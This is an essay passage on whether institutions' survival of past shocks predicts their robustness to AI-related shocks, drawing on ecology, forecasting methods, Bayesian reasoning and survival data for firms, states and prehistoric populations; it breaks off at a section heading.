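# Past institutional resilience as evidence of robustness to AI shocks

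## What it means to infer future resilience from past survival

Institutional resilience is an institution's ability to survive shocks and keep doing its job. An institution here is any lasting organisation or set of rules, such as a state, bank, court, health service or scientific journal. A shock is an event or rapid change that threatens an institution's ability to do its job. Ecologists and disaster planners have studied resilience for decades, and people who write about the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently adopted the idea. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) welcome this but worry that "resilience" will become an empty buzzword, because technology companies already use it to promote their philanthropy and their opposition to regulation.

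People often argue that governments, markets and universities will survive AI because they survived two world wars, a series of financial crashes and the arrival of the computer. The argument has some force, since an institution that has survived a war has withstood something a young one has never faced. How well that survival predicts resilience to another shock depends a good deal on what the shock is.

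The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several dangers that would affect institutions in different ways. Attackers may use AI to break into the computers of a hospital or a power company. AI may help a novice make a biological weapon. Fabricated audio and video may deceive customers or voters. Employers may automate jobs faster than workers can retrain, and AI systems may come to operate outside anyone's control. These dangers require different defences, so a country can be well prepared for one and badly prepared for another. A hospital needs offline backups after a cyberattack, but vaccines and contact tracing after a biological attack. Workers who lose their jobs need unemployment insurance and retraining.

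Asking whether an institution will survive "AI" in general therefore makes little sense. For this inference, a shock is novel if it tests capacities that earlier shocks did not, and by that standard some AI shocks are hardly novel. A hospital that has restored its files after an ordinary ransomware attack has already practised much of what it would need to do after an AI-assisted one, unless attacks come faster than its staff can recover from them.

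### Recovering, and remaining the same kind of thing

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Robustness is narrower. It is the ability to keep working through a given shock without serious loss of function. A court that closes for three months during an epidemic and then clears its backlog is resilient, but to be robust it would have had to keep hearing cases throughout. People who make the everyday argument usually cite recoveries, but a recovery does little for somebody who needed a hearing while the court was closed.

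*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, by the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973), drew a further distinction that much of the later literature builds on. Holling used "stability" for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, with more stable systems returning faster and fluctuating less. He used "resilience" for persistence, meaning how much change a system can absorb while the relationships within it stay the same. A system can have one without the other. In the spruce and fir forests of eastern Canada, an insect called the spruce budworm is rare for decades and then multiplies and destroys the mature fir. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s. These outbreaks make the forest unstable, but they also keep it going by clearing the fir that would otherwise crowd out the spruce and birch. Holling also cited thirty years of data on Canada's major forest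 insects. Populations in harsh climates swung widely and could absorb extremes, while those in mild climates were steadier but coped less well with a freak season.

He pictured the difference as a bowl with a slice cut out of its rim. The slope of the sides measures stability because it determines how fast a displaced ball rolls back to the bottom. Resilience depends on the bowl's width and the height of the rim's lowest point. A ball that goes over the rim does not come back, which represents the system settling into another condition. The US Geological Survey's *Ecological resilience* (2016) gives the social example of a thriving city that falls into a poverty trap, and adds that such shifts are hard to predict.

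A run of quick recoveries is good evidence that an institution recovers quickly, but it gives only a lower bound on how large a disturbance the institution can withstand. It shows that the institution could survive the worst disturbance so far, at the time and of that kind. Holling described a small crater lake in Italy that kept its low level of biological productivity while the surrounding country changed from steppe to grassland and then to forest. In about 171 BC the Romans built the Via Cassia nearby. The road seems to have altered the flow of water only slightly, yet the lake, after its long record of stability, changed quickly into a different, nutrient-rich state. This is only one lake, and the causal account is a reconstruction, but it shows how a system can absorb large shocks of one kind and still be transformed by a small shock of another.

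Ecologists ask of any claim of resilience what is resilient and to what. Simons and colleagues similarly argue that resilience to AI is always resilience to a given threat. *Resilience Thinking* (Folke, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes specified resilience, which concerns a particular part of a system and a particular kind of shock, from general resilience, which concerns all kinds of shocks, including completely novel ones. Increasing specified resilience can reduce general resilience. Folke and colleagues give the example of European travel, which came to rely more and more on improving air services while long-distance routes by land and water received less attention. The Icelandic ash cloud of 2010 then showed how poorly the travel system coped when jets could not fly.

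The everyday argument makes an unstated step from cases of specified resilience (to a war, to a crash) to a conclusion about general resilience. The step has some support. Surviving very different shocks is better evidence of general resilience than surviving the same number of similar ones, because whatever pulled the institution through presumably had to work in more than one setting. Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues (2012), in *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events*, name nine conditions that favour general resilience: diversity, modularity, openness, reserves, feedbacks, nestedness (levels of government that match the scale of a problem), monitoring, leadership and trust. They drew these from the literature and admit that specific steps for creating general resilience are hard to define. Some of the conditions also work against each other. Openness brings trade and outside help,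 but it also lets a banking collapse spread from country to country.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference-class forecasting is a method for making predictions from past cases without picking favourite examples. It started from a finding about how people plan. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. People rely on the first and neglect the second. One result is the planning fallacy, in which planners think through the parts of their own project and underestimate how long it will take, even when they remember earlier projects that ran late. Each possible delay looks unlikely, and they don't account for the chance that at least one will happen.

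*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team he belonged to that set out to write a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and took eight more years, and schools rarely used the result.

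Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps, with a publisher's sales forecast as the example. The publisher chooses a reference class, that is, a set of past cases with which to compare the new one, say books on the same topic. Next comes the distribution of outcomes in that class; suppose the average is 4,000 copies. An editor who has read the manuscript then gives an intuitive estimate, 12,000. The fourth step is to judge how well such estimates predict sales. If the editor could say which of two manuscripts would sell better 80% of the time, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The last step moves the estimate towards the class average in proportion:

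4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If outcomes were completely unpredictable, the best forecast for every book would be the average for its class, however much the editor liked it. Kahneman and Tversky suggested the procedure and noted that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, uses a version in which forecasters find a class of similar past projects, establish the spread of their outcomes, and place the new project within that spread. Reviewers first applied his figures in 2004, to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Based on past rail projects, an 80% chance of staying within budget required adding 57% to the base cost, for a total of £400 million. The method corrects both for honest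 optimism and for what Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners skew the numbers to win approval. Both can affect an institution's own assurance that it is ready for AI, so the everyday argument is right to draw on other cases.

Estimating an institution's chances from past survival requires a reference class of similar cases. The class has to be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) treats the choice as partly an art. States at war, offices that adopted computers and professions whose main task suddenly became cheap would each give a different base rate (the share of cases in which an outcome occurred), and people disagree about which of them AI resembles. Kahneman and Tversky's partial remedy for cases that look unique is to use a quantity that is easier to compare.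 For example, one can compare the percentages by which two unlike technologies exceeded their budgets even when their development costs are hard to compare. Similarly, instead of asking whether courts will survive AI, one might ask how much longer cases took whenever the number of filings doubled within a year.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that good comparison cases are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky's reply to the first worry was that a forecaster who tries to catch exceptional cases will raise many false alarms. That reply is sufficient for book sales, but it is less convincing when the exceptional case is the collapse of a health service, because catching one collapse might be worth many false alarms.

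### The inference in Bayesian form

A base rate is the place to start with an institution about which one knows nothing else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the amount by which the institution's own record should shift the estimate. The record is the list of shocks it has met and how it fared in each, including how much it lost. In terms of odds:

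odds of withstanding the next shock, given the record = odds without the record × (probability of such a record if it will withstand the next shock ÷ probability of such a record if it will not)

An institution's survival of past shocks is evidence that it will withstand the next one only if institutions that will withstand it were more likely to survive the earlier shocks than institutions that will fail. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the first group's probability of past survival divided by the second's. If both groups were equally likely to survive, the ratio is one and the record provides no evidence, however long it is.

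Suppose that an institution is either robust, in which case it survives 95% of shocks of a certain kind, or fragile, in which case it survives 70%. ("Survives" can mean "keeps working without serious loss of function", so a failure need not be the end of it.) The odds are even, so its chance of surviving a first shock is halfway between, 82.5%. Now it survives five. A robust institution does that with probability 0.95⁵, about 0.774, and a fragile one with probability 0.70⁵, about 0.168. The chance that this one is robust is therefore

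0.774 ÷ (0.774 + 0.168) ≈ 82%,

and its chance of surviving a sixth shock of the same kind is 0.82 × 95% + 0.18 × 70%, or about 90.5%. Five survivals have bought eight percentage points.

The sixth shock may differ in kind from the first five. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it tests the same capacities they did, and that if it doesn't, the institution has a 60% chance of surviving, whatever its record.

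| | Sixth shock tests the same capacities | 30% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Five survivals | 90.5% | 69.2% |
| Gain from the record | 8.0 points | 2.4 points |

The 30% represents carry-over, the degree to which coping with one kind of shock is evidence of coping with another, and the gain is proportional to it. The 60% is invented. Changing it to 20% or 90% would greatly change the overall chance of survival, but the record would still add 2.4 points.

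The severity of the past shocks also matters. If they were so mild that robust institutions survived 99% of them and fragile ones 97%, surviving five would raise the probability that an institution is robust from 50% to less than 53%. Failures are far more informative than survivals. In the original example, a fragile institution is six times as likely as a robust one to fail in any given shock, so one failure offsets the evidence from nearly six survivals. The calculation also depends on the five shocks being separate tests. If the same ally rescued the institution every time, they look more like one test, and one survival raises the probability only to 58%.

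### Four ways the inference can fail

Past survival may be a poor guide to future resilience because the record may leave out institutions that failed, the institution may have changed since it was last tested, it may be wearing out with age, or the shock may be of a new kind.

Survivorship bias arises when failures are missing from the record. If 1,000 institutions, half of them robust and half fragile, go through the five shocks, about 387 robust and 84 fragile ones survive. An observer who sees only these 471 may well conclude that institutions nearly always cope, although more than half failed. The 82% figure is correct for the survivors (387 of the 471 are robust), but calculating it requires the survival rates of 95% and 70% per shock, which nobody can learn from survivors alone. The curriculum expert's forecast was useful largely because he remembered the teams that gave up. Anthropic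 selection is the extreme case, since nobody can observe a history in which all observers died.

Change is harder to spot, because an institution can perform very well while its resilience falls. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave the example of dry grasslands in eastern and southern Africa. Wild herds grazed them in short, intense bursts, which kept productive grasses in balance with deep-rooted, drought-tolerant ones. Ranchers then introduced steady, moderate grazing by cattle. Output rose and the productive grasses took over, but a drought of a kind the land had previously absorbed could then turn it into shrubland. Holling saw something similar in the agencies that managed such resources, which grew more short-sighted as they pursued efficiency. By the 1980s he had also come to think that a crisis could jolt them into learning, so change can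 also strengthen an institution. In the worked example, a 20% chance that a robust institution has become fragile since the fifth shock would cut its chance of surviving the sixth from 90.5% to 86.4%.

Institutions can wear out with age or from the shocks themselves. Carpenter and colleagues note that a disaster erodes a community's capacity to organize and respond, so a community that survives one disaster may be less able to cope with the next. Suppose that each shock lowers the survival chances of robust and fragile institutions alike by two percentage points. After five survivals, the institution is still probably robust (83%), but its chance of surviving the sixth shock is 80.8%, slightly below its initial 82.5%. Its hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next period given survival until now, has risen despite its perfect record. Rules that predict how long something will last from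 how long it has already lasted assume that such wear is absent or too small to matter.

The tsunami that followed Japan's 2011 earthquake was a new kind of shock in the sense used here, although Japan had much experience of tsunamis. The wave was 14 metres high and went over sea walls that engineers had designed for waves of 5.7 metres at most. Planners had placed the back-up diesel generators of nuclear power stations on the assumption that the walls would hold, so waves that the walls stopped could not have tested the generators. Carpenter and colleagues add that earthquakes, floods and wildfires have fat-tailed distributions, in which extremes are much more common than under a bell curve. The worst event so far is therefore a very poor guide to the size of the next one to break the record.

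Researchers have mostly not measured how far AI shocks are novel in this way. Bengio and colleagues list protective measures that come from experience with dangers that did not involve AI, and found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work when AI is involved. One response is to examine the capacities directly instead of relying on past survival. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) do this in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* because there is little or no data on past responses to AI. They collect indicators such as medical stockpiles, emergency plans and the number of cybersecurity professionals. When they tried the approach on Australia, they found gaps, including in stockpiling for health emergencies, but could not easily tell whether the country was resilient enough because they had no defined standard or comparable scores for other countries.

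## Whether long-lived firms and states are less likely to fail

An institution's age is the simplest record of its resilience. Using it requires no list of past shocks and no judgement of how well the institution coped with each. Researchers have also collected dates for thousands of firms and hundreds of states, so they can test the everyday argument more easily with age than with most other records. If surviving makes an institution safer, or shows that it was safe all along, old institutions should fail less often than young ones.

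### Predicting from age alone

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from nothing but a count of past trials. His rule of succession assumes that the event has the same chance on every trial and that, before any trials, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another success is

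(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, an institution that has survived for 50 years has a 51/52 chance of surviving the next year, or about 98%. For one that has survived for 200 years, the chance is 201/202, or 99.5%. Multiplying these fractions year by year gives an n-year-old institution a chance of (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1) of lasting another m years, so the 50-year-old has a roughly even chance of reaching 100. The rule assumes that an institution's yearly chance of survival is unknown but never changes, so a long life only makes high values of that chance more plausible and doesn't make the institution stronger. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, and added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident than the rule allows.

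J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, reached nearly the same numbers by another route. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, retells how Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the date of his visit. He therefore had a 50% chance of having come during the middle half of the Wall's life. If a quarter of that life was over, the Wall had 24 years left. If three-quarters was over, it had two years and eight months. Gott told a friend that there was a 50% chance that the Wall's remaining life would fall between those limits, and it came down twenty years later. The general rule is

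probability that the future lasts at least Y times as long as the past = 1 ÷ (1 + Y),

because this happens whenever the visit falls within the first 1/(1 + Y) of the total. An institution thus has an even chance of doubling its age and a 10% chance of lasting another nine times as long as it already has. Gott applied the rule to Stonehenge, the Soviet Union and Broadway plays. He also applied it to the human species, which he gave a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

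Such forecasts would be right if lifespans followed the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on. Benoît Mandelbrot described the effect in 1982 and named it after an anecdote about the careers of comedians who met at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024), a study of how long signals from alien technologies might last, defines it as a remaining life expectancy roughly proportional to current age. Lifespans then follow a power law, in which the likelihood of a total lifespan L is proportional to L^−α. The average remaining life is proportional to age only if α is above 2, but the median is proportional to age whenever α is above 1. Gott's rule corresponds to α = 2, where the median remaining life equals the present age and the average is infinite because a few things last extremely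 long.

### Why Caves rejected the rule

Caves, a physicist, objected that Gott's rule ignores everything known about a thing except its age. He tested it on cases where the right answer is already clear. In one, an excited atom decays at a constant rate, with an average life of 20 minutes, and has been excited for 15 minutes. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting another hour, but the true chance is 5%, however long the atom has already been excited. In another, a prisoner knows that poison gas will fill the room once a timer has run for 30 minutes, and wakes to find that it has run for 20. Gott's rule gives the prisoner an even chance of at least another 20 minutes. In fact, the time left shrinks with each minute survived, and exactly 10 minutes remain.

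Caves used Bayes' rule to find the error in Gott's reasoning. An observer starts with some expectation of how long such things last. Learning that one has reached a certain age rules out shorter lifespans but doesn't change the relative odds of longer ones. Gott's reasoning about the date of his visit would have been correct if he had not known the Wall's age, but then he could not have turned it into a forecast in years. He knew the Wall went up in 1961, so his forecast should have depended on how long he thought such walls last.

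Gott's forecasts can still be right if the hazard rate equals one divided by the age, which is 10% a year at age ten and 1% at age 100. Caves showed that this amounts to knowing of no time scale on which the thing might end. Human institutions have such time scales, since their managers and their supporters' loyalties change over a generation or a lifetime. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old when it published Gott's rule in 1993, and the rule gives it a 50% chance of another 123 years. With a constant hazard of one in sixty a year, Caves got 13%. When he let the hazard fall with age but kept some influence from the sixty-year scale, he got about 30%. The journal's age is the same in all three calculations, so it can't show which is right. Caves thought that subscriber numbers and a balance sheet would be far better evidence.

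Caves also offered Gott a bet. People in Caves's department owned 24 dogs, six of which were over ten years old. For each of those six, Caves bet $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour.

### Falling, constant and rising hazards

Whether an institution's age is reassuring therefore depends on how the hazard rate changes with age. The table shows the chance of surviving another 50 years under three hypothetical patterns.

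| Age now | Falling hazard (1 ÷ age) | Constant hazard (1% a year) | Rising hazard (0.5% a year at age 50, 2% at 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 17% | 61% | 84% |
| 50 years | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 200 years | 80% | 61% | 32% |

If the hazard, or yearly risk of failure, falls with age, the oldest institutions are the safest. If it is constant, age doesn't help predict which institutions will fail, even though most of them may be quite safe. If it rises, older institutions are more likely to fail. An institution's age is therefore reassuring only if the hazard falls with age among similar institutions and whatever makes it fall will still work in the years ahead.

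Researchers who study organisations have proposed reasons for each pattern. The "liability of newness" is the idea that young firms fail more often because they are still acquiring skills and relationships, and data on American manufacturing plants and on Argentinian and Irish newspapers support it. The "liability of adolescence" describes firms that are safe until their starting capital runs out. Old firms may also accumulate rules that make them slow to change. The "liability of obsolescence" is the idea most relevant to novel shocks. A firm may become more competent with age by specialising, but this may also leave it more exposed to a kind of shock it has not met.

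### Listed companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, tested these ideas on more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a commercial database and as dead when it stopped. The companies that had died had a half-life (the time in which half of a group disappears) of seven years, but this figure is too low because it leaves out the thousands of companies still alive in 2009. Survival analysis, which includes those companies as having lasted at least until then, gave half-lives of ten to twelve years. A company's chance of disappearing in the next year was roughly the same at any age, so one that had been listed for 30 years was about as likely to vanish as one that had been listed for ten. This pattern held across business sectors.

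Many of the companies that disappeared had not failed. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. A company's factories and staff may keep working under another name after a takeover, so counting takeovers as deaths is a poor way to measure robustness. Daepp and colleagues therefore analyzed mergers separately from the other deaths and found that the risk of death stayed roughly constant with age in both groups, at slightly different rates. But the second group still includes companies that merely left the stock market and many whose cause of death the database lists as "other", so the result is only weak evidence about how the risk of bankruptcy changes with age.

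The study also tracks companies only from the time they join the stock market. By then, a firm has usually survived the years in which start-ups are most likely to fail, and it has just raised money from investors. Fewer companies died in their first few years on the market than would be expected if the risk of death had been constant.

A constant hazard cannot account for the oldest firms. Daepp and colleagues calculated that with a hazard of 10% a year, about 4,500 companies out of 100 million would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. With a half-life of ten years, about 95 would reach 200. Yet some companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries, and the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi operated from 578 until its liquidation in 2006. Either the hazard falls when firms become very old, or some firms had a much lower hazard from the start.

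### Premodern states and empires

States seem to become more likely to fail as they age, at least at first. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis to premodern states and found that the risk of termination rose over the first 200 years and then levelled off. The researchers explain in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that they compiled the lifespans of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. They found the same pattern in Seshat, a separate historical database with 291 polities, and it remained when they removed dynasties, which can end simply because a family line does. The risk rises more steeply in human ageing, where the chance of dying doubles every six or seven years.

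All this depends on knowing when a state began and ended. Kemp and an assistant built the main database described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) from earlier surveys and an encyclopedia of empires. The dates represent rough agreement among experts, who seldom define what they count as an end. An end may be the collapse of a whole society, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. The eastern Roman Empire could have ended in 1453, when Constantinople fell, in 1204, when crusaders sacked it, or with its territorial losses in the seventh century. Scheffer and colleagues used both the highest and the lowest credible dates. That deals with doubts about timing, but a coup may leave the same officials collecting the same taxes, so that the institution that matters to most people has not ended.

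The researchers suggest several reasons why states might weaken over two centuries. *Why civilizations collapse*, a 2024 article on Medievalists.net, lists deforestation and exhausted soil, disease in crowded settlements, the rising overhead costs of a complex society, and the concentration of wealth in a small elite. Such an elite tends to act in its own interest and respond slowly to new dangers. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author, argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and similar catastrophes are often only triggers, and that a state's internal condition determines whether they bring it down. If he is right, a state that survived a drought in its first century might not survive an equally severe one in its third.

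Lifespans alone cannot show which of these mechanisms was at work. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model that produces one of them. In the model, an agrarian state collapses when its elite outgrows the positions available to it. A small state that starts with a low population takes about 500 years to reach that point. States that form after an earlier one collapses start with more people and last only about 200 years. Rivals annex most other states before they can collapse this way.

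Some historical data contradict the finding that states age. Samuel Arbesman studied about 40 empires from before AD 600 and found that their risk of collapse did not change with age. Their average life was about 220 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, very close to the 207 that a constant risk would produce for that average. A statistical test found no significant departure from this pattern, but the test was lenient because Ciliberti had fitted the curve to the same data. He also measured each empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they fell, so their size did not indicate that collapse was near.

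The two results may differ because of which states the researchers counted. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state which collapsed within a few years may have left few traces, or historians may have classified it as a rebellion. Seshat mostly samples the past once a century, so it can easily miss a state that rose and fell between samples. If short-lived states are missing, young states look safer than they were. Wand built a model in which a state's risk of collapse stays constant, but longer-lived states are more likely to enter the database. This model fitted Kemp's data practically as well as the rising-risk model, and the Seshat data slightly worse. Wand does not present this as a refutation, but the lifespans in Kemp's database aren't enough to determine whether states age.

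Kemp's inclusion rules give some further reason for doubt. A state had to be able to function without relying on its ruler's charisma, which would exclude many states that died with their founder. Ciliberti's list does include several political entities that lasted only a few years, such as the Third Reich and the First Mexican Empire.

Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, with a half-life of ten years. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in modern Africa, reports that the hazard in some countries is U-shaped, starting high in a new system, then holding steady, then rising again as the system loses legitimacy. For states and listed companies, then, there is little sign that the hazard keeps falling after the early years, and findings differ mainly on whether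 it stays level or rises.

### How selection imitates growing strength

Where the risk of failure does fall with age, the survivors may not have become any stronger. Suppose 1,000 firms start in the same year. Half are steady, with a constant 2% risk of failing each year, and half are shaky, with a constant 20% risk.

| Years since the start | Steady firms left | Shaky firms left | Average hazard for the next year |
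|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 11% |
| 5 | 452 | 164 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 409 | 54 | 4.1% |
| 20 | 334 | 6 | 2.3% |

The average hazard falls from 11% to about 4% in ten years because most of the shaky firms have failed. No firm here has learned from experience, though the averages alone might suggest otherwise. Laplace's rule works the same way, except that it starts with every possible hazard instead of two. Demographers call such differences in the risk of death frailty. *Frailty or resilience*, a paper on health in medieval London, warns that hidden differences of this kind make a population's death rates hard to interpret.

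The average hazard among surviving firms can fall even while every firm gets weaker. If each firm's hazard grows by 3% of its current value every year, every survivor is about a third riskier after ten years, but the average still drops from 11% to 4.7%. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the general point in a paper on the Lindy effect, excerpted by the blog Climateer Invest in 2023, that even things that become less robust over time can display the effect.

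Daepp and colleagues found that listed companies that were larger at birth tended to live longer, so companies differ in their hazard. As a group of companies ages, the more fragile ones tend to drop out first, which should lower the average hazard. If the average stays level, either the differences are too small to matter much or individual companies become more fragile about as fast as selection removes the weak ones. By the same reasoning, if the risk for states rose for two centuries, the typical state may have been weakening faster than the average risk rose.

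Because of selection, a ten-year-old firm is still a safer choice than a new one for someone who cannot tell steady firms from shaky ones. In the example, choosing the older firm cuts the risk of losing it within a year from 11% to 4%, whether the firm improved or was always steady. The advantage disappears if an audit has already shown which type each firm is, because a steady new firm is as safe as a steady old one. The survivors' lower risk also does little to help a government that depended on all 1,000 firms, since more than half of them are gone.

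A firm's age is evidence that it will survive a new danger only if that danger also resembles the ones that removed the weak firms. Suppose a competitor starts selling an AI service that does these firms' main task for a fraction of the price. If this destroys 30% of both steady and shaky firms, ten-year-old firms do no better than new ones. The steady firms may also have been steady because they specialised in that task, as the liability of obsolescence would suggest. If 30% of them fail but only 10% of the shaky firms do, the service destroys 20% of new firms and almost 28% of ten-year-old firms.

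## Prehistoric populations and engineered systems under familiar and unfamiliar stress

The age of a firm or state measures how long it has survived, but not how many shocks it has been through. Repeated shocks might make a group better at coping, whatever its age. Testing this requires many groups that each went through several shocks, and a measure of how they fared each time. The broadest such comparison comes from archaeology, and at first sight it supports the idea.

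### Downturns in prehistoric populations

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 154 population downturns over 30,000 years in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics. They used radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population because more people leave more datable remains. Each date covers a range of years with varying probability, and adding up the probabilities for all the dates from a region gives a curve that rises and falls with human activity. To stop heavily excavated sites from dominating the curve, they pooled dates from the same site that lay within 50 radiocarbon years of one another.

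They then fitted steady exponential growth to each region and simulated 1,000 sets of dates from it. A downturn was any period of more than ten years in which the real curve fell below the range that the simulations made likely. Two formulas describe each one:

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| ÷ (b + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| ÷ (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Here b is the level at the start, x the lowest point and e the level at the end, and the vertical bars mean absolute value. "Resilience" in this study means recovery alone. If a population starts at 100, falls to 60 and ends at 90, its resistance is 1 − 80 ÷ 140, or about 0.43, and its resilience is 80 ÷ 50 − 1, or 0.6. Resistance is 1 if the population never falls. Resilience is 1 if the population returns exactly to its starting level and 0 if it stays at its lowest point.

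The resilience formula treats ending above the starting level like ending below it. A population that finished at 110 would also get 0.6. A low score can therefore mean an unusually strong recovery, as in central China, the Caribbean and Korea, where 11 downturns got negative scores because the population ended well above where it began, though still below the growth curve.

The frequency of downturns was the best predictor of both scores, accounting for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience (measured by eta-squared). Whether the cause was environmental, cultural or mixed made no significant difference. Farmers and herders went through downturns more often than people who lived from marine foraging or a mixture of sources. Riris and colleagues conclude that the spread of farming may have made populations more vulnerable to downturns but also better at coping with them through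 repeated exposure.

Recovery was usually slow and incomplete. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500. In 86% of cases the population was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, often because another downturn followed. These populations persisted, which is a kind of resilience, but most people who saw a decline begin would not have lived to see it end. Someone who asks whether courts or labour markets will cope with AI probably wants them to recover within a few years.

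### What could produce the pattern

Riris and colleagues use an unusual measure of "frequency". They divided each downturn's place in the region's sequence by that downturn's own length, then took logarithms. Before taking logarithms, the fourth downturn in a region gets 100 per thousand years if it lasted 40 years, but only 25 if it lasted 160. Short downturns therefore count as frequent ones, which alone could create a link between frequency and resistance.

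Suppose a population starts at 100, shrinks by half a point a year for the first half of every downturn, grows back at the same pace in the second half, and never learns from experience. A 40-year downturn bottoms out at 90, for a resistance of 0.82, and a 160-year downturn at 60, for a resistance of 0.43. High "frequency" goes with high resistance here because a short decline has less time to become deep. The example doesn't reproduce the link with resilience, since the population recovers fully in both cases, but that was the weaker of the two results. Counting the downturns in a fixed period before each new one, such as the previous thousand years, would separate the effect of practice from that of short duration.

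The sample also leaves out successes. A downturn is a shock that did visible harm, so a drought that a population survived without loss does not appear in the data. The researchers also excluded published studies that reported no downturns, and with them perhaps some of the most robust populations. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, describe a community that such a sample could miss. It lived beside an upland bog in north-east Ireland, near the upper altitude limit for growing crops. They used pollen in the peat to trace how people used the land, and ash from Icelandic eruptions in 1362 and 1845 to help date the layers. They found no lasting decline after the famine of 1315–17, the Black Death, or the famines of the 1740s and 1840s, so the community either escaped harm or recovered within a generation.

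It is hard to tell how including populations without downturns would change the result. They would strengthen the case that practice helps if they had met many shocks, but would show that a population can be robust without practice if they had met few. Some downturns in the sample may also not have been caused by shocks, since 65 of the 154 had no clear cause. Riris and colleagues dropped the shortest downturns because they were more likely to be artefacts of the statistical model.

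If the pattern is real, learning may explain it. The researchers speculate that hard times taught people about their surroundings, strengthened the networks through which knowledge spread, and prompted them to build infrastructure. Selection would produce much the same pattern. If the households and farming methods that coped badly disappeared in early downturns, later downturns hit a hardier population, just as older groups of firms contain fewer weak ones. Radiocarbon dates cannot separate these explanations, or reliably distinguish the descendants of survivors from immigrants who settled on emptied land.

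Tropical forests show a similar pattern, which teaching cannot explain. Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014), in *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, collected 283 disturbances from 71 fossil pollen records covering the past 20,000 years. Half of the forests would have taken more than 210 years to regain about 95% of their earlier extent. Forests at sites with more disturbances per thousand years regrew faster, and disturbance rate was the strongest predictor of recovery tested. Unlike Riris and colleagues, they divided the number of disturbances at a site by the time over which they occurred, so a short disturbance does not automatically count as a frequent one. However, if regrowth is fastest at the start, a new disturbance that interrupts it early will make the average rate look higher.

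Cole and colleagues attribute the result to adaptation and the sorting of species over long periods. Something similar could happen among institutions, but only where there are many of them and some can be lost. A country with thousands of restaurants may have hardier ones after a series of recessions because the weaker ones close. But it has only one central bank, which would have to become hardier by learning.

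The forests also recovered faster from some disturbances than from others. The median recovery rate was 2.84% a year after hurricanes and similar natural events, compared with 0.41% after clearing by people or changes in climate. However, only 13 events were of the first kind, and the differences between types fell just short of statistical significance. Cole and colleagues still warn against applying their main result to modern logging and burning, which recur within decades and take forms new to the forests. They cite other research in which more disturbance slowed recovery and was a sign of lost resilience.

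Neither study tests whether practice with one kind of shock helps with another. Riris and colleagues count droughts, migrations and unexplained declines together, so their result could come from populations that became good at surviving droughts and then faced more droughts. The result is therefore weak evidence of general resilience.

### When surviving one stress makes another more dangerous

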